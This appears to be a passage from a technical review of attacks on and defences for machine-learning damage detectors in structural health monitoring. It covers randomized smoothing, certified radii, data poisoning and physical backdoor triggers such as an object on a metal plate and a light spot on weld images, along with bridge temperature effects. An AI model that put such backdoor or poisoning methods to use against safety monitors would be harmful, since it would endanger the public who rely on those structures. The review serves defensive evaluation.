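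This defence aims to gather each state's records into a tight cluster, far from the boundaries between labels, so that an attacker would have to move a record further to change its label. But these distances are measured between the network's internal values, and a small change in the sensor readings could still change those values a lot. Only testing the defence against attacks can show whether the clusters help.

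### Distillation and randomized smoothing

Distillation trains a second network to reproduce a first network's probabilities instead of the bare labels. A setting called the temperature flattens those probabilities. The second network's output then tends to change very little around each training record, which leaves an attacker with almost no gradient to follow. This effect, called gradient masking, makes the decision boundary harder to find but does not necessarily move it further from the record. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, note that attackers later found ways round defences of this kind.

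Randomized smoothing makes many copies of a record, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to each, has the network label each one and outputs the most common label. The noise is usually much larger than the attacker's change and obscures it. Yang and colleagues class both smoothing and distillation as gradient masking. That seems wrong for smoothing, which has a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows everything about the network.

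### How the defences compared

The table shows the percentage of records that each model tested by Yang and colleagues labelled correctly, with a budget of 0.003 on the bridge and 0.1 on the frame. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small change that produces a wrong label, balancing the size of the change against its effect.

| Defence | Bridge, no attack | Bridge, iterative | Bridge, Carlini-Wagner | Frame, no attack | Frame, iterative | Frame, Carlini-Wagner |
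|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.51 | 26.75 | 1.19 | 99.60 | 6.53 | 0.00 |
| Distillation | 98.93 | 33.94 | 1.02 | 98.29 | 33.65 | 38.94 |
| Randomized smoothing | 97.94 | 29.23 | 17.15 | 99.51 | 29.31 | 0.00 |
| Fast adversarial training | 98.86 | 79.24 | 9.76 | 97.59 | 63.00 | 16.88 |
| PGD adversarial training | 94.81 | 80.30 | 25.19 | 98.47 | 69.47 | 25.24 |
| Mixed attacks with circle loss | 96.98 | 81.08 | 25.22 | 95.88 | 76.47 | 55.47 |

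Every form of adversarial training helped a great deal against the iterative attack, but against Carlini-Wagner the best bridge model was right only 25.22% of the time. A program that always gave the same answer would score about as well if the four states are equally common. Yang and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it isn't clear how many errors were missed damage and how many merely confused two cracks with one.

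The benefit of circle loss is harder to establish. On the frame, the new method scored 55.47% against Carlini-Wagner, compared with 25.24% for PGD training. But only the new method had trained on Carlini-Wagner examples, which could account for much of the difference. On the bridge, Yang and colleagues separated the effect of circle loss from that of training on mixed attacks, though not for Carlini-Wagner. Training on mixed attacks without circle loss scored 78.29% against the iterative attack, and adding circle loss raised that to 81.08%. Where they applied it in the network mattered about as much, and two of the seven placements they tried scored lower than leaving it out.

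The paper also gives two figures for PGD training under the same iterative attack on the bridge, 80.30% in the main comparison and 83.29% in a later test of how attacks transfer between models. If the later figure is right, plain PGD training did better than circle loss against this attack.

Protection also declines quickly beyond the budget. With circle loss, accuracy under the iterative attack fell from 81.08% at a budget of 0.003 to 57.15% at 0.005. Setting the budget is therefore a safety decision that should depend on what an attacker could do to the sensors, which the paper doesn't examine.

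The defence makes the detector less accurate when nobody is attacking it. On unaltered bridge records, accuracy fell from 99.51% to 96.98%, which means about six times as many errors. A detector that labels one record an hour would make an error roughly every day and a half instead of every eight or nine days. On the frame, errors became about ten times as common.

The defence can also make the model more accurate when the sensors are noisy. With random noise of 0.005, the defended bridge model was 97.28% accurate and the undefended one 80.54%. With noise of 0.001, the undefended model was still more accurate.

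Attacks did far less harm when the attacker had no access to the detector, but this protection is lost if the attacker obtains the model. When Yang and colleagues computed the iterative attack on a substitute network, the undefended bridge model still labelled 75.46% of records correctly, and the circle-loss model labelled 93.98% correctly.

### What a certified radius covers

A certified radius is a distance around a record within which the label provably cannot change, or cannot change with a stated confidence. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard formula for smoothing:

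R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here p_A is the probability that a noisy copy of the record gets the most common label, and p_B is the probability that it gets the second most common. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, and Φ⁻¹ gives the value for a given share. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because 99% of the curve lies below 2.33.

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. The engineer knows only that a share p_A of the noisy copies get label A. Of all the networks that fit this fact, the worst for the defender has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the record a distance d towards that boundary reduces the share from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). Label A keeps its majority if the reduced share is more than a half, which is true when d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The general formula gives the same distance, because p_B is 1 −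 p_A when there are only two labels.

Yang and colleagues used σ = 0.003 on the bridge. Suppose that 99% of a record's noisy copies get the right label and 1% get another. Then

R = (0.003/2) × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.007

This radius is not directly comparable with the attack budget of 0.003, although it is more than twice as large, because the budget limits the change to each reading (L∞) and the radius limits the straight-line length of the whole change (L2). A change of 0.003 in each of 320 values has length 0.003 × √320 ≈ 0.054, so the radius is only about an eighth of the length of the full attack. The guarantee would cover a change of 0.003 in any five of the values, but not in six.

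To cover the whole attack with the same probabilities, σ would have to be about 0.023, nearly eight times the value used, and the network would have to label 99% of copies correctly under this much heavier noise. Even the circle-loss model's accuracy fell to 86% at σ = 0.007. If the network also labelled 86% of a typical record's copies correctly, the radius would be about 0.0076, smaller than the 0.0096 that the same estimate gives for σ = 0.005. Increasing σ would not help without more training on noisy records. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues train the network on records with the same noise as that used for smoothing. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) likewise attributes the poor performance of many smoothed classifiers to networks that cannot cope with the noise.

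Smoothing looks more promising for the frame. With σ = 0.1 and the same probabilities, the radius is 0.23, while an attack that changes all 1,640 numbers by 0.1 has length 4.05. But the circle-loss network was 92.82% accurate under noise of σ = 1.0. By the same rough estimate, smoothing it at that level would give a radius of about 1.5, more than a third of the attack's length. Yang and colleagues may have chosen a σ far too small to show what smoothing could do.

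The engineer also has to estimate p_A by sampling, because nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network. Showing with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.99 requires the network to give the same label to 688 noisy copies in a row. Yang and colleagues accepted a failure probability of 0.1, a hundred times the 0.001 that Cohen and colleagues used in most of their experiments. Cohen and colleagues certified a small image with 100,000 copies in 15 seconds on one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, so a detector that labels one record an hour has time for the extra sampling that greater confidence requires.

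A certified radius does not show that the label is correct. If the network consistently labels a cracked bridge as healthy, smoothing can certify that wrong label.

### Putting the budget in physical units

Yang and colleagues don't give a unit for the budget of 0.003, so an engineer can't tell directly whether it is a large or small change in acceleration. They relate it to real sensors only by stating that the signal-to-noise ratio stayed between 25 and 50 decibels, which they describe as typical of monitoring systems. By the usual definition, the attack's amplitude was then between 0.3% and 5.6% of the vibration's. That range is too wide to establish whether sensor noise would hide the attack.

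If the software divides each acceleration by a scale s before passing it to the network, a budget of ε corresponds to ε × s in physical units. The engineer then compares this with the sensor's noise, which manufacturers usually give as a density that must be multiplied by the square root of the bandwidth.

On a hypothetical bridge where s is 0.05 m/s², a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change each reading by up to 0.005 m/s². An accelerometer with a noise density of 10 millionths of g per √Hz, measuring over 100 Hz, would have noise of 100 millionths of g, or about 0.001 m/s². The allowed change is about five times that noise, so it might stand out in a quiet recording at night but not while a train is crossing.

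Features need a different conversion. After rescaling, each of the frame's 1,640 numbers has its own scale, so a budget of 0.1 does not correspond to a single physical quantity. A natural frequency is easier to convert. If a 2 Hz frequency normally scatters by 0.01 Hz and the attacker may shift it by 0.35 of that, the shift is 0.0035 Hz, or 0.175% of the frequency. Frequency varies with the square root of stiffness, so this shift could cancel the effect of a uniform stiffness loss of about 0.35%. Owners would probably find the budget most useful in this form, because it shows how much damage an attacker could hide.

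### Newer defences for sensor records

Several groups have since worked on certificates for sensor data, though not with records from bridges or buildings. Dong and colleagues smoothed networks that classify time series. On a dataset of chlorine readings, raising σ from 0.1 to 1.6 increased the average certified radius of one network from 0.144 to 3.228, but its accuracy fell from 82.1% to 54.8%. All three network designs ended up at about 55%, as they would if they were predicting the most common class largely regardless of the record.

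The same smoothing protected some datasets much better than others. At σ = 0.4, an attack of length 0.5 succeeded on 79% of the chlorine records but on only 18% of a set of motion records. Dong and colleagues reduced the 79% to 47% by running one network several times on each record, with different parts blanked out each time, and taking a vote of the outputs. An owner can't assume that a defence that worked on another kind of sensor data will also work on data from a bridge.

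Straight-line distance is also an awkward measure for time series, because if a recording starts a few readings late, almost every value changes although the vibration is the same. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) therefore certifies anomaly detectors using dynamic time warping, a distance that first lines up the two records in time. The certificates cover both hidden anomalies and false alarms, and the method works with detectors that are already trained. In one test, an attack reduced an unprotected detector's F1 score from 0.682 to 0.084, while the protected detector scored 0.948.

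A detector can be certified as robust and still be almost useless. One credit-card fraud detector had a certified radius above zero for 99.86% of its inputs but an F1 score of 0.003.

Time warping is a particular problem for vibration records because stretching one by 1% lowers every frequency in it by about 1%, which is also the effect of a 2% loss of stiffness. Under a distance measure that discounts stretching, a healthy record and a damaged one could be nearly identical, and a certificate would then guarantee them the same label. Liu and colleagues limit how far readings may shift in time, but for a bridge that limit would have to rule out any stretching large enough to match the smallest frequency change that matters. Their method also gives no certificate unless the straight-line radius exceeds the amount by which the record varies within the permitted shift. Vibration readings swing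 back and forth quickly, so many records might get no certificate.

In formal verification, the engineer specifies a set of inputs, and a program works out every output the network could produce from them. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) explains that the exact calculation is generally hard, so tools often compute a larger set that is certain to contain all the real outputs. If every output in the larger set has the right label, the network is proved robust for those inputs. If not, the result may be inconclusive.

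In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) applied their verification tool to a network that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment. Of 62 required properties, the tool proved 10, disproved 47 and left 5 undecided. The failures are also useful, because engineers can see from them where the network breaks its specification.

For networks too large for this, Tumlin and colleagues offer a probabilistic mode. It guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that the output for a randomly drawn input falls within the calculated set at least 99.9% of the time. This is a good guarantee for random disturbances, but an attacker would look for inputs in the remaining 0.1%.

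The network for the Los Alamos frame is a good candidate for exact verification because it has only 17 hidden units. If these are of the common type that is either on or off, they have at most 131,072 combinations, which a computer could check one by one. Verification could also use the L∞ budget directly, without the loss from converting it into a straight-line radius.

Applied projects have mostly focused on systems other than damage detectors. The EU-funded project GuardAI names intelligent infrastructure among the uses of its research, but the defences that *D2.2* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) describes for it are mainly for the cameras and laser scanners of vehicles and drones.

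### Attacks designed for the defence

Researchers distrust defences that have been tested only against standard attacks. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many apparently effective defences, and Liu and colleagues warned in 2026 that adaptive attackers can often bypass uncertified ones. In a serious test, therefore, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Against smoothing, the attacker would try to change the majority vote, not just the result for one noisy copy. Against circle loss, the attacker could try to move the detector's internal representation of a damaged record into the healthy cluster.

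Yang and colleagues gave their attacks full access to each model's weights, which is a strong test in one respect. But they used standard attacks and describe none built for circle loss. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, they fixed the weight on changing the label at 0.0001. Trying several weights might have found more errors, so even 25.22% could be too optimistic.

Certificates also need attack tests, because the software that computes them can contain mistakes. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certified accuracy with accuracy under attacks transferred from another model and calls this "a consistency check, not a replacement for the formal guarantee". If attacks within the certified radius change labels more often than the stated failure probability allows, the calculation contains an error.

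A detector's accuracy under an attack is an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy, because a better attack could lower it further. A valid certificate gives a lower limit. For the circle-loss bridge model at a budget of 0.003, the upper limit is 25.22%, and Yang and colleagues give no lower limit.

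## Attacks carried out through the physical world

Yang and colleagues computed attacks that could change each of a record's roughly 320 values separately. Someone standing on a bridge can push on the structure, place something on it or interfere with a sensor, but they can't control each value separately because physics determines how the values change.

### From a file to a sensor

Suppose an attacker shakes a bridge at one point, with a force whose strength at frequency f is F(f). Sensor j then records

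Yⱼ(f) = Rⱼ(f) + Hⱼ(f)F(f) + Nⱼ(f)

Here Rⱼ is the response to ordinary traffic and wind, Nⱼ is noise, and Hⱼ is the frequency response function from the attacker's position to sensor j. The attacker chooses the force F, but the structure determines every Hⱼ, so one choice of F at each frequency sets the change at all 18 sensors. Making 18 unrelated changes would take at least 18 separately controlled sources and accurate knowledge of every Hⱼ, which drifts with temperature.

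Timing matters most for rapid changes. If a wave of frequency f arrives late by a time τ, the error is 2 sin(πfτ) times the wave's amplitude. At 8,192 readings a second, a delay of one reading (0.12 milliseconds) causes an error of less than 1% at 10 Hz but about 75% at 1,000 Hz. An attack that depends on changing each successive reading differently would therefore fail if it arrived slightly late.

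The recording equipment filters out frequencies too high for its sampling rate, including any part of the attack in that range. Software that averages many segments of the vibration record weakens disturbances that aren't synchronized with the measured force.

Some detectors use a structure's natural frequencies to identify damage. An extra force makes the structure vibrate more but, for small vibrations, does not change these frequencies. Extra mass lowers them, as damage usually does, so an object on the deck might cause a false alarm. To hide damage, an attacker would have to raise the frequencies again by stiffening the structure or making it lighter.

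Research on camera-based models has found the same gap between digital and physical attacks. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) studies adversarial patches, which are stickers designed to make a model mislabel the object they are on. It warns that digital tests can mislead because many ignore the sticker's angle, position and lighting. *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* likewise notes that attacks on an image's pixels don't transfer well to the real world, although researchers still use them to judge safety-critical systems.

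### Data poisoning and backdoors

An attacker who can influence training has an easier task. Data poisoning means altering the training data so that the model learns something false. In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the data so that the model gives a chosen wrong answer whenever a trigger is present. The attacker can pick a trigger that is practical to produce, rather than having to find a precise change that fools the finished detector.

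According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), stamping a small square on a few training images can be enough to plant a backdoor, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changes. An owner who checks the model only on ordinary images would probably miss the backdoor. Real objects such as sunglasses and stickers can also work well as triggers, but the results depend on placement, viewpoint and image quality.

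A trigger can also be a sequence of events. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) describes an audio model with a backdoor that responds to a beep followed by a bark. Neither sound alone activated it, nor did the two in reverse order. Such a trigger is unlikely to occur by accident, and an owner who tested one suspicious sound at a time would miss it.

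Most bridges have no labelled records of damage to falsify, but an attacker could contaminate the healthy baseline of a novelty detector. Suppose that a share p of the baseline records comes from a damaged state, which lies at a Mahalanobis distance D from the healthy average. If both states scatter equally, the distance measured against the contaminated baseline falls to

D′ = (1 − p)D / √(1 + p(1 − p)D²)

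If D is 10.7, the average for the strengthened KW51 railway bridge, 5% contamination would reduce it to about 4.0 and 10% to about 2.9. An engineer who set the threshold so that 2% of the baseline records exceeded it would then miss most records from the damaged state. The same can happen without an attacker if a bridge is already damaged when monitoring begins.

### The backdoor on a metal plate

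CEA-List, a French research institute, reported in June 2026 that it had used a physical object to trigger a backdoor in a structural monitoring system, and called this the first experimental demonstration of its kind. The system inspects a metal plate with piezoelectric sensors, which convert movement into voltage, and a neural network estimates the position and size of any defect. The attacker wants the network to underestimate the size of a serious defect so that it seems too small to need repair.

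*Deceiving Defect Detection*, a set of slides for a workshop in Paris on 17 September 2025, gives the most detailed account of a physical attack. The network in the slides receives an image of a plate and outputs two coordinates and a radius. Kulakovskyi, Miorelli and colleagues describe one way to make such an image in related work by CEA-List and the aerospace company Safran. Guided waves travel between every pair of sensors, and software combines the signals into an image of the inspected area.

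The training set contained 1,810 simulated images and 272 experimental ones. The researchers added an equal number of images with the trigger and labelled each with a defect radius of zero. They counted the attack as successful when the estimated radius fell below 1 mm, the threshold at which the owner would intervene.

They first tried digital triggers. The standard method replaces part of the image with a pattern:

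x′ᵢⱼ = (1 − Mᵢⱼ)xᵢⱼ + MᵢⱼTᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the original value of a pixel and Tᵢⱼ is the pattern's value at that position. The mask Mᵢⱼ is 1 where the pattern goes and 0 elsewhere, so the rest of the picture, including the defect, stays the same. A static trigger succeeded in 98.2% of cases and a dynamic one in 85.7%.

A real object scatters the waves and so changes how the defect appears. This confused the network about where the defect was, because training gave it clean and triggered images that showed the same defect differently but had the same coordinates. The researchers responded by changing the training loss to

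average over clean images of (L_loc + βL_rad) + γ × average over triggered images of (βL_rad)

L_loc is the squared error in position, L_rad is the squared error in radius, and β and γ are weights. The triggered images now trained the network only to output a radius of zero, so they no longer interfered with its position estimates.

Even so, the physical attack succeeded in only 51.8% of cases at the time of the workshop. It worked when the object and the defect were both far enough from the ring of sensors, and failed when one blocked the waves from reaching the other. By June 2026, CEA-List put the success rate at over 80% with the physical trigger and over 90% with digital ones, and said the detector behaved normally on ordinary data. The institute did not explain the improvement and was still preparing a full paper. The improvement could have come from better training, which would make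 the attack more dangerous in general, or from choosing favourable positions for the object, which would help only an attacker who knew roughly where the defect was.

The test was probably small, since all three percentages on the slides fit a test set of 56 images, with 55, 48 and 29 successes. If so, sampling error alone makes the 51.8% uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

The 1 mm threshold is also smaller than the clean network's average error in radius, 1.51 mm, so some defects might fall below the threshold without any backdoor. Measuring the backdoor's own effect would require knowing how often an unpoisoned network underestimates the same defects with the same object on the plate. *Cyber-kinetic attacks using Artificial Intelligence*, a CORDIS report on KINAITICS, the EU project that included this work, describes a public demonstration in which the poisoned model suppressed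 alarms but detected the defects correctly after defensive retraining. The object therefore probably didn't hide them by itself.

"Normal behaviour" also needs some qualification. In September 2025, the physical backdoor apparently raised the average radius error on clean data from 1.51 mm to 2.06 mm. *Deceiving Defect Detection* calls this a slight degradation, but an owner with a strict acceptance test might reject a model whose error was a third larger than expected.

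The attack assumes extensive access. Half the training images carried the trigger, and the researchers also changed the training loss. Someone who can only add files to a data store could not change the loss, so the realistic attacker is whoever trains the model, such as a supplier or an insider at one. Of the three places of access that Champneys and colleagues identified, this attack needs the model and the data during training, and later the structure itself.

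As a defence, the researchers adapted Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small pattern that can force the same output on many inputs. They found it relatively easy to identify a model poisoned with a digital trigger, though only under strong assumptions. They report no such result for the physical trigger. CORDIS doesn't describe the data used for the defensive retraining. If it included correctly labelled images of the trigger, the owner would have to know what the trigger was.

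### From a plate to a bridge

The laboratory plate resembles some parts of a bridge, such as a steel deck plate or the foot of a rail, more than others. Guided-wave sensors on these parts would also inspect a small area with a known pulse. An object in the waves' path could plausibly have a similar effect, although paint, welds, bolts and temperature changes would also alter the signal.

Vibration monitoring of a whole bridge differs much more from the experiment. Adding 1 kg to a vibrating mass of 500 tonnes, at the point of greatest movement, lowers the natural frequency by about 0.0001%. The ordinary scatter of 0.5% in the earlier 2 Hz example is 5,000 times larger. A detector whose only input is natural frequencies could not be trained to respond reliably to such a trigger. The attacker would need a much heavier object, an unusual pattern of movement or an object close to one sensor.

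To keep a crack hidden, the trigger would also have to stay in place and work despite changes in weather and traffic. An inspector might find and remove it.

### A light on a weld

Cameras give an attacker more options because anything visible can be a trigger. *An Illumination Based Backdoor Attack Against Crack Detection Systems*, by Huo, Schmies and colleagues, uses a spot of light. The detector monitors laser welding for solidification cracks, which form as the molten metal hardens. The researchers produced real cracks by welding stainless steel sheets 1 mm thick while a machine stretched them, and filmed the process at 778 frames a second. Without an attack, the network was 99.26% accurate.

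The light itself was computed. Software brightened each pixel by

T = I(1 − D/R)

where I is the brightness added at the centre, D is the pixel's distance from the centre and R is the radius of the spot. If the researchers added the spot to the 128 × 64 pixel image that the network receives, as their coordinates suggest, a radius of 20 pixels covers about 15% of the picture. It is inconspicuous only because stray light is common during welding.

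Huo and colleagues poisoned the training data in two ways. In the poisoned-label attack, they added the light to one video of a crack and labelled the frames as crack-free, which affected about 2% of the training data. In the clean-label attack, they added the light to frames correctly labelled as crack-free, so an inspector checking the labels would find no errors. They also changed the contrast of those frames to make the network rely more on the light. This attack required poisoning far more of the training data, 40% in their main setup.

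| Attack | Radius | Added brightness | Position of light | Crack frames missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label | 18 | 180 | centre | 52.57% |
| Clean-label | 20 | 180 | centre | 94.86% |
| Clean-label | 20 | 180 | corners | 49.71–86.29% |
| Poisoned-label | 17 | 170 | centre | 80.57% |
| Poisoned-label | 19 | 170 | centre | 94.29% |
| Poisoned-label | 19 | 170 | corners | 45.71–66.86% |

Accuracy on unlit frames stayed between about 98% and 99% in all these tests. When Huo and colleagues poisoned 70% of the crack-free frames, the clean-label attack hid every crack frame, but accuracy on unlit frames fell to 92.23%, which might raise suspicion.

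The attack was sensitive to details that are hard to control in practice. Reducing the radius by two pixels, or moving the light to the least favourable corner, almost halved the success rate of the clean-label version. The formula also omits the reflections a real lamp would cast and the change it would cause in the camera's exposure.

These percentages measure the share of crack frames missed, and a detector can miss most frames of a crack and still find it. The figures are consistent with a test set of 175 crack frames, probably from a single video. At 94.86%, the network still recognised nine of those frames, so a system that raises an alarm after one positive frame would have found the crack. In the examples that Huo and colleagues plot, the alarm came 122 frames late for one attack and 132 for the other. At the camera's frame rate, those delays are about 0.16 and 0.17 seconds, during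 which the laser advances less than 3 mm. Such a delay could matter to a machine that adjusts the weld during welding, but would make little difference to a later inspection.

Huo and colleagues also don't report how an unpoisoned network performs on the lit frames. Adding 180 to pixel values that can't exceed 255 may wash out the crack, especially at the centre, where the attack worked best. Part of the effect could therefore come from glare, which would concern an owner even if nobody had poisoned the data.

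### Cracks in concrete and roads

The evidence for concrete is thinner. In *Counterfactual Image Generation for adversarially robust and interpretable Classifiers*, Bischof, Scheidegger and colleagues (2023) trained one network to redraw damaged objects as undamaged and the reverse, and a second to label images as undamaged, damaged or fake. They used 458 photographs of concrete, but only to test whether the difference between the original and redrawn images outlined the crack. They tested robustness to projected gradient descent attacks on a set of more than 5,800 images of apples, some with worm damage. On the apple images, training with the redrawn images made the second network more robust, and its "fake" score gave a measure of its uncertainty. It is unknown whether the benefit carries over to concrete.

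In *Geometry Aware Guided Loss for Deep Crack Recognition*, Chen (2022) used attacks on a crack dataset, CRACK2019, as a measuring tool, counting how many rounds of projected gradient descent it took to make the network mislabel each example. Examples near the boundary between "crack" and "no crack" needed fewer rounds. Chen's new training loss guides examples towards reference points for their class, an aim similar to that of circle loss.

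*An Adaptive Structural Learning of Deep Belief Network for Image-based Crack Detection* (2021) also uses the term "adversarial examples", but for photographs that the network mislabels and a person can label correctly, with no attacker involved. Civil engineers reviewed the 4% of images that the network had misclassified in SDNET2018, a public set of photographs of bridge decks, walls and pavements. About half of these, or roughly 2% of all images, had the wrong label in the dataset. Huo and colleagues needed to poison about the same share for their poisoned-label attack. An owner who finds a few wrong labels in a set of crack photographs therefore can't easily tell whether someone planted them.

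None of these three papers gives a success rate for an attack on photographs of concrete or road cracks. A physical attack might use paint, a sticker or a shadow. Ordinary stains and joints already cause detectors to make mistakes, but a drone photographs the same surface from several distances and angles, and an attacker's mark would have to mislead the detector in most of those pictures.

### Interference with the sensors

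An attacker could also disturb the instruments instead of the structure. Laboratory experiments have shown that sound can corrupt the output of some chip-sized accelerometers, and that false radio signals can make satellite positioning receivers report the wrong place or time. The accelerometers tested were mostly inexpensive parts like those in phones and drones. Many bridges use different instruments in sealed housings, so the results may not apply to them.

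Interference with satellite positioning signals could affect a monitoring system. Some long bridges use these signals to measure how far the deck moves, and some systems use them to keep the sensors' clocks synchronized. A clock error of 1 millisecond shifts a 2 Hz vibration by only 0.7 degrees of its cycle, but shifts a 100 Hz vibration by 36 degrees. A detector that compares rapid vibrations across sensors could therefore give wrong results even if every accelerometer worked properly.

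Disturbing a sensor is much easier than controlling it. Erratic readings may be enough to cause a false alarm or lead an engineer to switch the sensor off. To hide damage, an attacker must produce believable readings that agree with those of neighbouring sensors. CORDIS warns that attacks on sensor measurements can be disastrous for digital control systems and the processes they run. But a damage detector usually controls nothing directly, so an engineer has a chance to question a false reading before anyone acts on it.

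### What has been shown at full size

Monitoring of the KW51 bridge showed that a physical change to a full-size bridge, in that case a repair, can change a detector's output, which is a necessary step in a physical attack. None of the attacks described here took place on a full-size bridge or building. The physical trigger worked on a laboratory plate, the welding attack used real cracks but simulated light, and the interference tests involved individual sensors and receivers.

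Several steps remain untested on a full-size structure. No experiment reviewed here placed a trigger on a bridge and activated a backdoor through its monitoring system, or kept such an attack working through months of weather and traffic. None produced a consistent false reading across a bridge's sensors from outside, or used a physical mark to hide a real crack from an inspection drone. A trial could safely test the two backdoor steps by running a deliberately poisoned copy of the detector alongside the real system, without using the copy's output in decisions about the bridge.

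## What changes between the laboratory and a structure in service

A damage detector on a real bridge has to work despite frost, heat, traffic and failing sensors, even if nobody attacks it. Weather and use change the measurements, an effect engineers call environmental and operational variation, and laboratory tests leave most of it out. The Z24 bridge in Switzerland is the usual benchmark for comparing this variation with damage, because researchers monitored it through the seasons and then deliberately damaged it.

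### Seasons and damage on the Z24 bridge

The Z24 was a concrete overpass above the A1 motorway between Bern and Zürich, with a main span of 30 m and two side spans of 14 m. It had no known structural problems, but it was demolished at the end of 1998 because a new railway beside the motorway required a longer side span.

*Structural Health Monitoring of a Prestressed Concrete Bridge* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) reports that the healthy bridge's first four natural frequencies varied by 14% to 18% over nine months. For the damage tests, engineers lowered a pier by up to 95 mm, tilted its foundation, simulated spalling and a landslide, and finally broke some of the steel tendons that keep the concrete compressed. The falls in this table are calculated from the frequencies that *Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge* (Brincker, Andersen and Zhang, 2002) lists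 after each step.

| | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency before damage | 3.88 Hz | 5.02 Hz | 9.83 Hz | 10.28 Hz |
| Seasonal variation while healthy | 14–18% | 14–18% | 14–18% | 14–18% |
| Largest fall in the damage tests | 4.9% | 7.4% | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| Fall after the last tendon rupture | 1.3% | 6.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The seasons therefore changed these frequencies about two to four times as much as the damage did. Gowdridge, Dervilis and Worden (2022), in *On the application of topological data analysis*, report a larger difference, with changes of about 30% from temperature and 7% from damage. They don't explain how they calculated the 30%, so the lower range is safer to use.

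The last row of the table is more worrying than the seasonal figures. Lowering the pier caused the largest fall in three of the four modes, and those frequencies had mostly recovered by a second reference measurement. When the tendons were broken, none of the six measured frequencies changed by more than about 0.6% between the last test before the first rupture and the test after the third. Brincker and colleagues explain that vibration depends directly on a structure's stiffness, not its strength. A bridge can lose some of its strength while the concrete stays almost as stiff, and a detector that uses only natural frequencies could then miss the damage even without an attack.

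Comparing records taken at the same temperature removes much of the seasonal variation. How well this works depends on how much the frequency still scatters at a given temperature. *Some remarks on the influence of temperature-variations, non-linearities, repeatability and ageing*, by Maas, Schommer and colleagues, puts that scatter at 2.5% for the Z24's first frequency. The 4.9% fall from the lowered pier would stand out against this scatter, but it would hide the 1.3% fall that remained after the tendon ruptures. On a small bridge at Useldange in Luxembourg, the scatter was 13%, enough to hide every fall in the table.

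*One year monitoring of the Z24 bridge* nevertheless concluded that normal and abnormal changes could be distinguished, and later groups have repeated this with several statistical methods. That result covers a sequence of severe damage to one bridge, with nearly a year of records from before the damage.

### Why a healthy structure's frequencies change

Temperature affects several parts of a bridge at once. Asphalt changes the most. Its stiffness falls fortyfold, from about 20,000 MPa at −10 °C to 500 MPa at 40 °C, according to Maas and colleagues. Rubber bearings and the ground under the supports also respond to temperature. If a bearing or the soil around it freezes, a support that normally lets the deck move may hold it in place, which abruptly raises the bridge's natural frequencies.

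Frost probably explains much of the Z24 bridge's seasonal variation. Maas and colleagues give a slope of about 0.1% per degree for its first natural frequency. The air temperature varied by 45 °C, so a constant slope would change the frequency by only about 4.5%. At the Useldange bridge, the slope was seven times as steep. A temperature correction fitted to one of these bridges would be badly wrong on the other.

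Heat can also remove a feature. On the highway overpass in *Tracking the normal modes of an overpass highway bridge* (2025), the deck's thermal expansion made one mode of lengthwise vibration disappear. A detector that takes a fixed list of frequencies as input is then missing one, and its label may depend on how the software fills the gap.

Buildings can respond to warming in the opposite way from bridges. *Ambient vibrations of age-old masonry towers* (2019) reports that the frequencies of a tower in Lucca, Italy, tend to rise as the weather warms. A simulation supports the explanation that warm masonry expands and partly closes its small cracks, which stiffens the tower. Below freezing, the trend reverses and the frequencies rise as the temperature falls. The frequencies also lag behind the temperature above freezing, but not below it. A detector that corrects for the current temperature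 with a single straight line would get both the reversal and the lag wrong.

Traffic adds mass and makes the structure vibrate harder. Suppose a 40-tonne lorry stands at the middle of a span whose vibrating mass is 500 tonnes. If the lorry moved rigidly with the deck, the frequency would fall to √(500/540) of its original value, a drop of about 3.8%, which is close to the effect of the lowered pier on the Z24's first mode. A real lorry sits on springs, so the effect is usually different. Harder vibration changes the frequency even without extra mass, because concrete contains small cracks that open and close. Maas and colleagues lowered Useldange's resonance by 2.4% just by increasing the shaking force from 900 to 5,400 newtons.

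Field studies differ on whether traffic changes a bridge's natural frequencies. *Investigation of the Natural Frequency Change of the Suspension Bridge* found that stronger vibration, mostly from traffic, lowered the frequencies and had a larger effect than wind. Hu, Tang and colleagues saw no clear effect of traffic on a concrete motorway bridge in Berlin, but they averaged the frequencies over an hour, which may have hidden the effect of individual lorries.

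Concrete also shrinks and creeps as it ages. At Useldange, frequencies changed by up to 2% between 2007 and 2010 with no damage. The first frequency could differ by 1% even between two tests done within half an hour with the same controlled shaking force.

Another Luxembourg bridge, the Champangshiehl, shows how these influences complicate a damage test. Engineers cut its tendons in four steps until about half were severed locally and cracks were visible. The frequencies changed by only about 15%, and the frequency of one twisting mode rose by up to 7.2%, although any theoretical model predicts a fall. Maas and colleagues attribute the rise to errors and perhaps temperature, even though the bridge had no asphalt and all the tests took place within a month. A network trained on those records could learn to treat this rise as a sign of damage.

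### Fourteen years on a motorway bridge in Berlin

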